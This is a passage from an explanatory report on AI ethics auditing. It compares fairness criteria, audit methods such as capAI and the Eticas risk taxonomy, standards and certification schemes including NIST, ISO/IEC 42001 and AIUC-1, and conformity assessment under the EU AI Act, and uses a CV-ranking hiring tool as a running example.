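The choice between equal selection rates and equal error rates depends largely on why the base rates differ. If group B has fewer qualified applicants because its members had worse access to training, an employer that demands only equal error rates will reproduce that disadvantage in its workforce. If "qualified" means "resembles past hires", the base rates may result from earlier discrimination. Someone who believes either explanation has a reason to care about selection rates. Someone who thinks the measure of qualification is sound, and that schools are a better place than recruitment to correct unequal opportunity, has a reason to prefer equal error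 rates.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), which applies the conflict to hiring, suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker and error rate balance to applicants. An employer wants to know how far it can trust the shortlist, while an applicant wants to know whether a qualified person will be accepted, which also affects whether it is worth becoming qualified. How a tool is used matters too, because a false high-risk rating does more harm if it leads to a longer sentence than if it leads to an offer of support.

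An auditor can measure how far the tool falls short of each of the three criteria and estimate the effects of a repair. But choosing a criterion means deciding who should bear the harm from the tool's mistakes, and that decision belongs to a legislature, a regulator or the managers who answer for the tool. If the auditor chooses, a contractor has made policy for everyone who applies, while a vendor that chooses after seeing the results can pick the criterion its product passes. The people responsible should therefore name the criterion and give their reasons before testing starts, so that the auditor can check the result against their choice and others can dispute that choice.

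### capAI: translation by checklist

In *capAI*, Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) tried to turn ethical principles into checks that an organisation could perform. They designed the procedure for companies preparing for the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, and for others that wanted to apply voluntary codes. They also reviewed 106 public controversies over AI systems. Half involved intrusions on privacy, 30% involved bias, and 14% arose because people could not get an explanation of a decision.

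The procedure has 40 items across five stages of a system's life: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. Each item specifies who must answer it (a senior manager, product owner, project manager or data scientist) and usually what evidence they must supply. The answers form an internal review protocol, which the company keeps confidential. Two shorter documents draw on the same work: a datasheet for the EU's planned public database and an optional scorecard for customers and others.

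For the hiring tool, a senior manager would first record the company's values and explain how the company will show that it follows them. The project manager would define performance criteria, check whether the training data were representative and assess the choice of model for fairness. Before release, a data scientist would test how the tool performs on protected attributes such as sex or race. After release, the product owner would set up a complaints process, and the senior manager would schedule regular reviews of the tool against the company's values.

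This makes it hard for a company to adopt fairness only as a slogan, because each task belongs to someone an auditor can question. Yet when the criteria conflict, *capAI* leaves the decision to the company. It lists 18 example fairness metrics and advises developers to discuss with stakeholders what a fair outcome would be, but it prescribes neither a metric nor a target value. Two companies could complete all 40 items for the same hiring tool and reach opposite conclusions because one chose error rate balance and the other statistical parity. Floridi and colleagues accept this limit, writing that how to rank values that cannot be reconciled is "fundamentally a political question".

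A company should select its metrics and targets at the design stage, before anyone knows how the system performs, so that it cannot redefine success afterwards. This offers some protection against a convenient choice, but the procedure relies heavily on written descriptions, and a company could complete the item by accurately describing a weak test.

### One risk, several frameworks

Audit firms also have to deal with clients that answer to several frameworks at once, each with its own vocabulary. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe how their firm, Eticas, handles this. The taxonomy divides AI risks into 70 subcategories, each narrow enough for a single test procedure, and links them to 18 outside frameworks.

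The hiring tool fits the subcategory of disparate impact on protected groups, meaning systematically different, usually worse, outcomes for their members. This subcategory has ten links to eight frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, an ISO standard, two documents from NIST and a risk catalogue from IBM. None of the ten is an exact match. The ISO link, for instance, is to a requirement that an organisation assess its systems' impact, which a company could do while its hiring tool continued to disadvantage people. The firm can reuse one test result as evidence under several frameworks, but the result does not prove compliance with any of them.

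The taxonomy separates the risk from the ways it can appear, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues call mechanisms. The risk here has four: unequal access to opportunities such as jobs, worse service for some groups, barriers for disabled people, and disadvantages for people in more than one protected group. An overall impact ratio covers only part of this risk. If the tool selected men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, it could still reject Black women unusually often.

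To get from a mechanism to a verdict, Eticas runs a test, calculates a metric, converts it to a severity from 0 to 5 and then assigns a grade from A to E. Its fully worked example, on leaks of personal information, uses published test results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers put email addresses into the model's input and measured how often it revealed them. The model revealed none when the input contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Eticas rates these results at severities 1, 4 and 5. The worst severity determines the grade, so the model receives an E. An average of 45% would have hidden that the model's protection failed after just one example.

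The severity bands contain ethical judgements. Eticas assigns the highest severity when a model reveals at least 60% of the personal data a user has entered, but the threshold is only 30% for personal data from the model's training, because the people concerned may not know that the model holds their data. The distinction is reasonable, and others can challenge it because Eticas has published these thresholds. The firm keeps most of its other thresholds private as part of its business, so a client or regulator who sees only a grade cannot tell how much harm Eticas was prepared to accept. The published thresholds are a first attempt, and the example uses benchmark data, so it does not show how well the method works in a client's live system.

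### Principles that resist measurement

Fairness between groups is one of the easier principles to measure, since an auditor can count how many people a tool selects from each group. Auditors have no comparable unit for measuring autonomy, dignity or accountability.

In the expert group's guidelines, respect for autonomy means that AI systems should not subordinate or manipulate people, who should keep full self-determination. An auditor of the hiring tool could count how often recruiters overrule it, but the figure would be ambiguous. If recruiters overrule 2% of its decisions, the tool may be very good, or they may be approving its choices without reading the applications. Auditors usually substitute a process check, in which they look at whether the organisation has taken certain steps. They might confirm that recruiters have the authority, training and time to disagree with the tool.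 This is useful evidence, but recruiters could have all three and still defer to the tool.

Dignity is even harder to check. A company could select both groups at equal rates and still make every applicant perform for a camera and send rejections without explanation. Some people would find this degrading and others just impersonal. An auditor could check whether the company consulted applicants and whether a rejected person can speak to a member of staff, but these measures show only that the company has considered how it treats people.

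Accountability is hard to measure for a different reason. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes it as a relationship between an agent and a forum, which is a person or body entitled to question the agent. The forum must be able to demand information, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction. The paper's historical example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 allowed 25 barons to demand redress from the king of England and to use force if he refused. By this definition, a company is accountable only if somebody else has power over it, and an auditor can't determine that from the company's software.

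Process checks cover parts of this relationship. *capAI* asks for the name of the person responsible for upholding the company's values and for a short description of the complaints process. A company can supply both and still fail Kun's test if nobody outside it can force a change. A stricter auditor could also check what the complaints process achieves by following a sample of complaints to see who answered them, whether the complainant could reply, and whether anything changed as a result.

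### What the research on audits covers

The academic literature concentrates on the principles that are easier to measure. From 3,331 search results, Laine and colleagues selected 93 studies of ethics-based AI auditing, all from before March 2022. Fairness or justice appears in 83 or 84 of them (the review's table and text differ by one), and transparency in just over half. About 40 discuss the avoidance of harm, a similar number discuss responsibility, and 25 discuss privacy. Only 13 discuss freedom or autonomy, mostly as a background value rather than something to audit. None discusses dignity, solidarity or sustainability.

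The review also sorts 31 ways of defining fairness, bias, transparency and accountability by whether they focus on social or technical matters, and by whether they concern the process of building and running a system or the outcome.

| Focus | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 14 | 7 |
| Technical | 8 | 2 |

Definitions about process thus outnumber those about outcomes by 22 to 9. Laine and colleagues grouped similar definitions together, so a single entry in the technical-outcome cell covers statistical parity, error rates and predictive parity. The counts therefore don't show how often the field measures outcomes. The small number in that cell may partly reflect agreement that fairness metrics are statistics, even though researchers disagree about which to use.

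The review is also limited because it counts studies rather than audits and covers only academic work from before the spread of chatbots. It selected studies that discussed principles in the EU expert group's guidelines, which shaped what it could find. Still, its findings resemble auditors' own accounts of their work from 2022, which described a narrow focus on bias, privacy and explainability.

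### Do measurable criteria crowd out the rest?

Critics can argue that this pattern does harm. Laine and colleagues suggest that bias receives so much attention because it lends itself to formal definitions and technical fixes, while auditing researchers neglect wider questions such as job losses and autonomous weapons. The same could happen inside a company, where managers who receive a score for bias but none for autonomy would have a reason to spend the budget on bias. Outsiders who see a report headed "ethics audit" may then believe that the auditor examined all the company's principles, when the auditor tested only one aspect of one of them.

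Supporters of measurement reply that nobody enforces a principle that nobody can test. If a company promises only to respect human dignity, a regulator has no specific violation to prove, and a rejected applicant has none to cite. Measurement can at least produce an unwelcome result, as it did with the impact ratio of 0.69. These supporters argue that critics should ask for better criteria for the neglected principles, since removing the measurable ones would not make companies take autonomy more seriously.

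The reply is persuasive about vague promises, but it depends on the assumption that enforcement requires a number. If an auditor samples 50 complaints and finds that nobody answered any of them, that is evidence of poor accountability even without a scale to score it. The reply also doesn't address the false impression that a narrow audit can create. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have a partial remedy. When their taxonomy includes a mechanism that Eticas has no test for, the firm's test plan shows an empty slot. An auditor could likewise list whole principles, such as autonomy and dignity, as untested in the report. This would make it harder for the company to present a good fairness score as proof that it had kept all its ethical commitments.

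## Which standards and guidelines do audits refer to?

Auditors can draw criteria from many documents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a count of at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk alone, most of which only name the risks. Value statements, such as the OECD's principles, set out which subjects matter, and risk guidance describes how an organisation might look for problems. Only a few documents contain requirements that a third party can certify. Some of these apply to an organisation's processes and others to a single product.

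The vendor of the CV-ranking tool can again serve as a test case, because nearly all of these documents address fairness in some way.

### Value statements

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and fairness, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that also covers the environment, gender and culture. It later added a method for governments to assess how ready they are for AI and a questionnaire on the ethical impact of a particular system.

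An auditor could cite either document to show that an audit of the CV tool should cover fairness, but neither contains a test of whether the tool is fair. This is probably because governments with very different laws had to agree on the texts.

The EU expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* set out seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination. In 2020 the group turned these into a self-assessment list for developers, known as ALTAI, with questions such as whether the developer has a procedure for avoiding unfair bias. The process includes no outside check of the answers, but an auditor can start from a completed list and ask the developer to prove each "yes".

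None of these bodies certifies that companies comply with its text, so a vendor that advertises its tool as "aligned with the OECD principles" is giving its own opinion.

### Guidance on risks and impacts

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. It divides risk management into four functions. An organisation sets policies and responsibilities ("Govern") and establishes what a system is for and whom it may affect ("Map"). It then tests and tracks the risks ("Measure") and decides which ones to act on ("Manage"). AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary in a database of AI policies, lists the qualities that NIST expects of a trustworthy system, including safety, privacy, transparency and fairness "with managed harmful bias".

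One outcome under "Measure" is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. An auditor can check whether the CV vendor did so, which makes the framework more useful in an audit than a value statement. But the vendor could achieve this outcome whether it documented an impact ratio of 0.70 or 0.95, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework.

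The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) reported. In August 2026 NIST still described the revised version as in progress. The passages on harmful bias may change or be removed, so a contract or audit report that cites the framework should name the version. NIST also published a profile for generative AI in 2024 and proposed another for critical infrastructure in April 2026.

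ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to carry out and document an impact assessment, which covers a system's foreseeable effects on individuals, groups and society. Both standards consist of recommendations (marked by "should" in ISO's documents) and contain no requirements (marked by "shall") that a certifier could check a company against.

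### ISO/IEC 42001, step by step

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO/IEC (2023) describe as the world's first management system standard for AI, applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It requires the organisation's managers to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, keep records, audit their own work and correct what goes wrong. An annex suggests fairness as a possible objective, but the standard has no fairness metric or threshold.

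If the CV vendor wants a certificate, it must first decide its role and the scope of the certification. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026), written by two employees of the certifier Schellman, explains that a company must work out whether it is a user, provider or developer of AI, and that the certified scope names the AI systems it includes. The vendor could include its ranking tool and leave out a newer product that scores video interviews. The certificate would then give no assurance to an employer that bought only the video product.

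The vendor next carries out an impact assessment, asking how the tool could affect applicants, particular groups of them, and society. It uses the results in a risk assessment, where it estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk and records them in a register. The vendor might find that the tool marks down people with gaps in their employment, many of them women. It could then change the tool or add a safeguard. The standard also allows a designated manager to accept any remaining risk.

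To treat the risks, the vendor chooses controls, specific measures such as checks on data quality or a channel for staff to report concerns. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, by RiskProfs' count. For the employment gaps, the vendor would probably choose the control on verification and validation, which requires it to define how it tests the tool and what criteria it applies. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability" and must justify any Annex A control it leaves out. It must also conduct an internal audit and a management review before the certifier arrives.

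ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers of management systems, divides the certification audit into two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the vendor is ready for stage two. In stage two, they check whether staff do what the documents describe. They might pick three releases of the ranking tool and ask for the bias test that the vendor's procedure requires before each. A missing test would be a nonconformity. If a nonconformity casts doubt on whether the whole management system works, the vendor must fix it before receiving a certificate. If it is minor, the certifier can accept a plan to fix it. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

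A certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, in which it samples parts of the management system and follows up on earlier findings. Before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole management system again for recertification. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the vendor stops meeting the requirements. The vendor may retrain its model many times between visits, and a customer has to trust that the vendor's own processes will catch any problems this introduces.

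### From accreditation body to certifier to company

The customer's trust also depends on the certifier, so ISO/IEC (2025) published requirements for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. The standard adds AI-specific rules to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1, as EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains.

Under these rules, each auditor must have worked in IT or data protection for at least four years and with AI systems for at least one. Auditors must also complete 24 hours of relevant training and have recent experience auditing other management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's technology, line of business and legal obligations. It must also know the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005, so those two documents influence certification audits even though organizations cannot be certified against them.

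An audit team leader normally needs to have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because there are few experienced AI auditors, three audits under ISO's information security standard are enough until the end of 2027.

A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. These rules prevent a certifier from judging its own advice, but it still has an incentive to please the client, who pays for the audit and can hire another certifier next time.

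The rules on access are looser. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold any confidential information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access. A company could obtain a certificate without showing the certifier its code or training data, if the certifier judged the remaining evidence sufficient.

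ISO and IEC write the standards but do not certify organizations. Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom, check the certifiers and can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria. They also evaluate one another. In July 2026 the accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). DQS, another certifier, describes the accreditation arrangements as still growing. A firm without accreditation can also sell a document that mentions ISO/IEC 42001, so customers should look for the accreditation body's name on a certificate as well as the certifier's.

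### A certified vendor with a biased tool

Suppose the CV vendor has its certificate. Its policy commits it to fairness, and its test procedure requires the tool to accept qualified men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other. On a test set of past applicants, the rates are 80% and 78%. The vendor files the result and releases the tool. The certifier's auditors see that the vendor set a criterion, ran the test and kept the record, and they report no nonconformity.

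When the retailer uses the tool, its records show the same impact ratio as before, 0.70. The retailer's applicants may differ from those in the test set, or the test set's labels may repeat the prejudices of earlier recruiters. Even if the test is accurate, a tool can meet one fairness criterion and fail another. The certification procedure did not require anyone to calculate the impact ratio, and although the vendor met its own criterion, there is still a large gap under the retailer's four-fifths rule.

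Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives a similar example of an organisation that has excellent documentation but deploys a biased hiring model, and writes that a management system audit "will not catch that". Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits of AI systems, so it gains if customers consider management certificates insufficient, but the standards bodies' own rules support him on this point. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The vendor may therefore advertise its certified management system, but may not use that certification to justify putting a certification mark on the ranking tool.

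The certificate becomes more useful after the retailer complains. The vendor's procedures should require it to record the complaint, investigate it and correct the cause. If the vendor ignores the figures, the surveillance auditors can report a nonconformity, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. Testing the tool alone would reveal the gap once, but wouldn't show whether the vendor had any means of preventing another. Brown therefore recommends both management certification for the organisation and a separate assurance engagement for claims about a system.

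The same limit applies to certificates held by the most advanced developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The announcement described policies for responsible development, testing and monitoring, transparency towards users, and defined responsibilities for oversight. The certificate covers the management system but does not certify any Claude model as safe. Anthropic obtained it before ISO/IEC 42006 existed.

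### Schemes that examine a product

Buyers often want to know about the product itself, and several organisations publish criteria for assessing it. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes the 7000 series of standards on ethics in technology. IEEE 7000 sets out a design process in which engineers identify the values of the people a system affects and turn them into design requirements. IEEE 7001 defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for audiences such as users and accident investigators, so an auditor can report a level instead of an impression. IEEE 7003 covers algorithmic bias.

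IEEE also runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd, in which assessors examine an AI product against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The retailer would learn more about the CV tool from a CertifAIEd certificate than from ISO/IEC 42001. But the certificate would cover only the version and use that the assessors examined, and the retailer would still need to find out which measure of bias they applied.

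ForHumanity, a non-profit, relies largely on volunteers to write audit criteria for particular laws. It phrases each criterion so that the answer is yes or no, which makes audit results easier to compare. Auditors have less discretion as a result, while the people who draft the criteria have more. Passing an audit does not bind a regulator unless the regulator has approved the scheme.

Singapore's government introduced AI Verify in 2022 as a voluntary testing framework with open-source software. It combines questions about a company's processes with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness, and the software produces a report that the company can share. The framework sets no pass mark, and according to the scheme's documents, a system may still be biased or unsafe after testing. The CV vendor could use it to produce comparable figures cheaply, but somebody else would have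 to judge them.

The newest scheme combines two private standards, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) on subjects such as security, confidentiality and privacy. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The two organisations present their joint offering as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, Bramwell reported in October in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The SOC 2 criteria may soon change, because the AICPA is taking comments on a draft update until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*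 (2026).

AIUC-1 is closer to an actual test than most of the older documents. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues mapped the risk of leaking personal data to outside frameworks, they found an exact match among AIUC-1's controls, a close match in NIST's generative AI profile, and a narrow match in the EU's AI Act.

In 2026 KPMG announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to hold an AIUC-1 certificate. According to CFO Dive, the certificate covers only one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG staff by voice and summarises their expertise. A KPMG representative told the publication that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

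The scheme's weak point is independence. AIUC both owns the standard and approves the auditors, whereas a separate accreditation body checks the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. KPMG is also joining the consortium that helps shape the standard behind its own certificate. But AIUC's involvement in insurance could encourage demanding tests, since an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to want them. There is no published record yet of whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

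### The documents compared

| Document | Issuing body | What it asks for | Can a company or product be certified? | What a good result means, and its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | OECD | Commitment to five broad values | No | The company endorses the values; nobody has tested its conduct |
| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | Government action on values and policy areas | No | A government or company accepts the aims; no product has passed anything |
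| Ethics Guidelines and ALTAI | EU expert group | Answers to questions on seven requirements | No | The developer has considered the questions; its answers may be wrong |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Work under four risk functions | No | The organisation looks for risks; the remaining risk may be high |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC | A process for managing AI risk | No | The process follows accepted advice; no third party has confirmed it |
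| ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO and IEC | A documented impact assessment | No | The organisation has considered who may be affected; harm may still occur |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | A working AI management system | Yes, the organisation | Processes within scope meet the standard; the product may still be biased |
| IEEE 7000 series | IEEE | Design processes and, in some standards, graded properties | Through separate schemes | The designers followed a method or reached a level; other values remain unchecked |
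| CertifAIEd | IEEE | Evidence on four ethical criteria | Yes, the product | The assessed version met the criteria; later versions may not |
| Audit schemes | ForHumanity | Yes-or-no proof of compliance with set criteria | Yes, where a scheme exists | The system met each criterion; a regulator may disagree |
| AI Verify | Singapore's government and the AI Verify Foundation | Process checks and technical tests | No | The report gives measured results; there is no pass mark |
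| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | AICPA and AIUC | Company controls and tests of an AI agent | SOC 2 gives an opinion; AIUC-1 gives a certificate | Controls and a named agent met the criteria; other agents are outside the scope |

### What the auditor still has to add

An EY representative told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors look to NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 but have to supplement them, sometimes with help from software developers.

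Brown uses ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information, to identify the gap in AI auditing. The standard governs how the assurance provider works. It contains no criteria for AI, but it requires any criteria used to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A stated limit on the difference in selection rates between groups could meet this requirement, but "the tool is fair" would not. If a recognised body has issued the criteria, auditors can presume that they are suitable. Otherwise, somebody must develop criteria for the particular engagement, and the auditor must judge whether they are good enough. Brown finds that this is still the case for most AI audits.

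Recognised criteria would make it harder for a vendor to propose ones that suit its product, but progress on them is slow. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft from August, and the agency is preparing a separate proposal for a testing standard. That proposal will give organisations a general approach without focusing on specific test methods, so an auditor would still have to look elsewhere for a bias test and its threshold.

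### Who writes the standards

The committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 writes the ISO/IEC standards on AI. National standards bodies are members and send experts, and other international organisations can contribute as liaisons. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) is identical to the international text, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian issue of the same standard's European edition. Companies certified to the standard in either country are therefore following rules written by a committee that most people have never heard of. A European edition is not automatically a harmonised standard, which companies can follow to be presumed compliant with EU law.

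Taking part in such a committee requires technical knowledge and years of meetings. A large developer or a certifier can treat this as a business expense, but a group that represents job applicants seldom can. Some participants also have a commercial interest in the outcome. BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells certification, for example. Reading the rules can cost money too. ISO/IEC (2025) list the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006 at 159 Swiss francs, while NIST, the OECD and UNESCO publish their documents for free.

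Private schemes can be even narrower. Schellman, the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, attributes the standard to a consortium of more than 60 "enterprise security leaders", and KPMG now puts the membership above 250. These members buy and protect software for large companies, so they have more reason to care about data leaks and unreliable agents than about whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

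ISO and IEC say their procedures are open to a range of interests. National bodies represent their countries, governmental and non-governmental organisations can join as liaisons, and anyone can send comments on a standard to their national body. Outsiders therefore have a formal way to take part, but they are unlikely to use it if they don't know a draft exists.

NIST reports that AI standards need many perspectives "not typically involved in standardization", including those of people whom AI systems affect, but that it is hard to include them and still keep up with the technology. Its earlier risk framework took 18 months and drew on more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government. For formal standards, NIST is now trying "zero drafts", in which it collects public comments, writes a thorough draft and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The first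 full draft, on public documentation for AI models and datasets, came out in July 2026. Commenting by email is much cheaper than joining a committee, so the approach could bring in groups that now stay away. These groups would have less influence over the final text than committee members, who can change the draft once it enters the private-sector system.

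## How does the EU AI Act connect standards with conformity assessment?

Companies follow most technical standards by choice and gain no legal guarantee by doing so. Under the EU's AI Act, however, if a company follows certain European standards when it builds a high-risk AI system, the authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements those standards cover. The company can rely on this presumption in its conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. For most uses that affect people's rights, including hiring and lending, the company carries out the assessment itself.

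### From legal requirement to harmonised standard

Since 1985, EU legislators have regulated many products by writing "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission described this method in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For high-risk AI, the process has five steps.

1. The Act sets broad requirements for risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, which is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must also have a quality management system.
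2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write detailed standards. It made its first request for AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025. A joint committee called JTC 21 does the drafting.
3. The Commission reviews each finished standard. Among other things, it checks that the text leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that other people could reproduce the tests.
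4. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and following it creates the presumption of conformity.
5. The provider assesses its system or, in some cases, goes to a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments.

A provider may prove compliance without following the harmonised standards, but it then has to work out for itself what evidence would be enough. If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard that it thinks falls short of the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

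### Who carries out the assessment

The conformity assessment route depends on the type of system. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, and Annex I lists laws on particular products. The dates below come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026.

| System | High-risk duties apply from | Who assesses it |
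|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, public benefits, policing, border control and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other products in Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on the law for that product |
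| AI in machinery, cars, aircraft and other products in Annex I, Section B | Depends on the law for that product | Depends on the law for that product |

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. When the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems.

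The Omnibus also lists codes that define what each notified body may assess. The only Annex III categories on the list are the three biometric ones. A hiring software vendor therefore couldn't get a notified body's certificate under the Act, although it could still pay a private auditor for an opinion.

An assessment by a notified body is considerably more demanding than a provider's review of its own work. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can get access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests are unconvincing, the notified body must run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model, including its parameters. A hiring or credit-scoring tool can go on sale without this assessment, though the provider may arrange one voluntarily.

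In a recital to the original Act, the legislators explained that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have most of their experience in product safety, and systems such as hiring tools pose different kinds of risk. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

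Self-assessment makes some sense, since a certificate from an assessor who doesn't understand the risks could be worse than none. But it depends on somebody noticing when a provider gets it wrong, which is harder with hiring tools than with most products. People can usually tell when a lift has failed, but a rejected applicant seldom knows how the tool treated anyone else, so she may not know she has reason to complain even if it discriminated against her.

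### The CV-ranking tool under the Act

Under the Act, the vendor of the CV-ranking tool is the "provider" and the retailer is the "deployer". The vendor first has to classify the tool. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some minor uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, but never a system that profiles people. The tool is high-risk because it profiles applicants by using their personal data to evaluate them.

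The vendor must then gather its evidence. Because the tool runs on a licensed language model, the vendor needs a written agreement specifying the information and technical access the model's developer will provide. The vendor must also examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or threshold.

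The Act lets the vendor use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to test for bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The vendor must protect the data and delete them afterwards. The Omnibus gave deployers a similar permission, so the retailer may be able to run its own checks, though that provision does not require it to.

When the documentation is complete, the vendor carries out the assessment, which the Act calls "internal control". The vendor checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the documentation shows the tool meets them too, and that the design process and post-sale monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product and registers the tool in an EU database. The vendor must keep the declaration and documentation for ten years, and repeat the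 assessment if it substantially modifies the tool.

Suppose the vendor reuses the fairness test from its ISO/IEC 42001 procedure. The tool passed that test, but its impact ratio in the retailer's records is 0.70, which fails the retailer's four-fifths rule. The tool can still carry the CE marking, and no outsider has considered which test was more appropriate. Because the marking is the vendor's own declaration, the retailer should ask to see the evidence behind it.

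The Act's controls are stronger after a tool is sold than before. The vendor must monitor the tool, correct it if it does not comply, and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A national authority can demand the documentation, investigate, and order the tool off the market. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain the documentation through that authority. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. These powers give the vendor a reason to assess its tool honestly, if the authorities have the staff to use them.

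### How missing standards delayed the law

The duties for systems in Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. By February 2026, the Commission had not cited any standards for the AI Act. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on.

AI is harder to standardise than most products. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point to systems' random behaviour, their dependence on data and the immaturity of evaluation methods. A language model may rank the same CV differently on two attempts, whereas repeated tests on a lift cable give roughly the same result. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found more ordinary problems with the level of detail, the scope and structure of individual standards,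 and how the standards fitted together.

CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures that October. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, which was after the original deadline.

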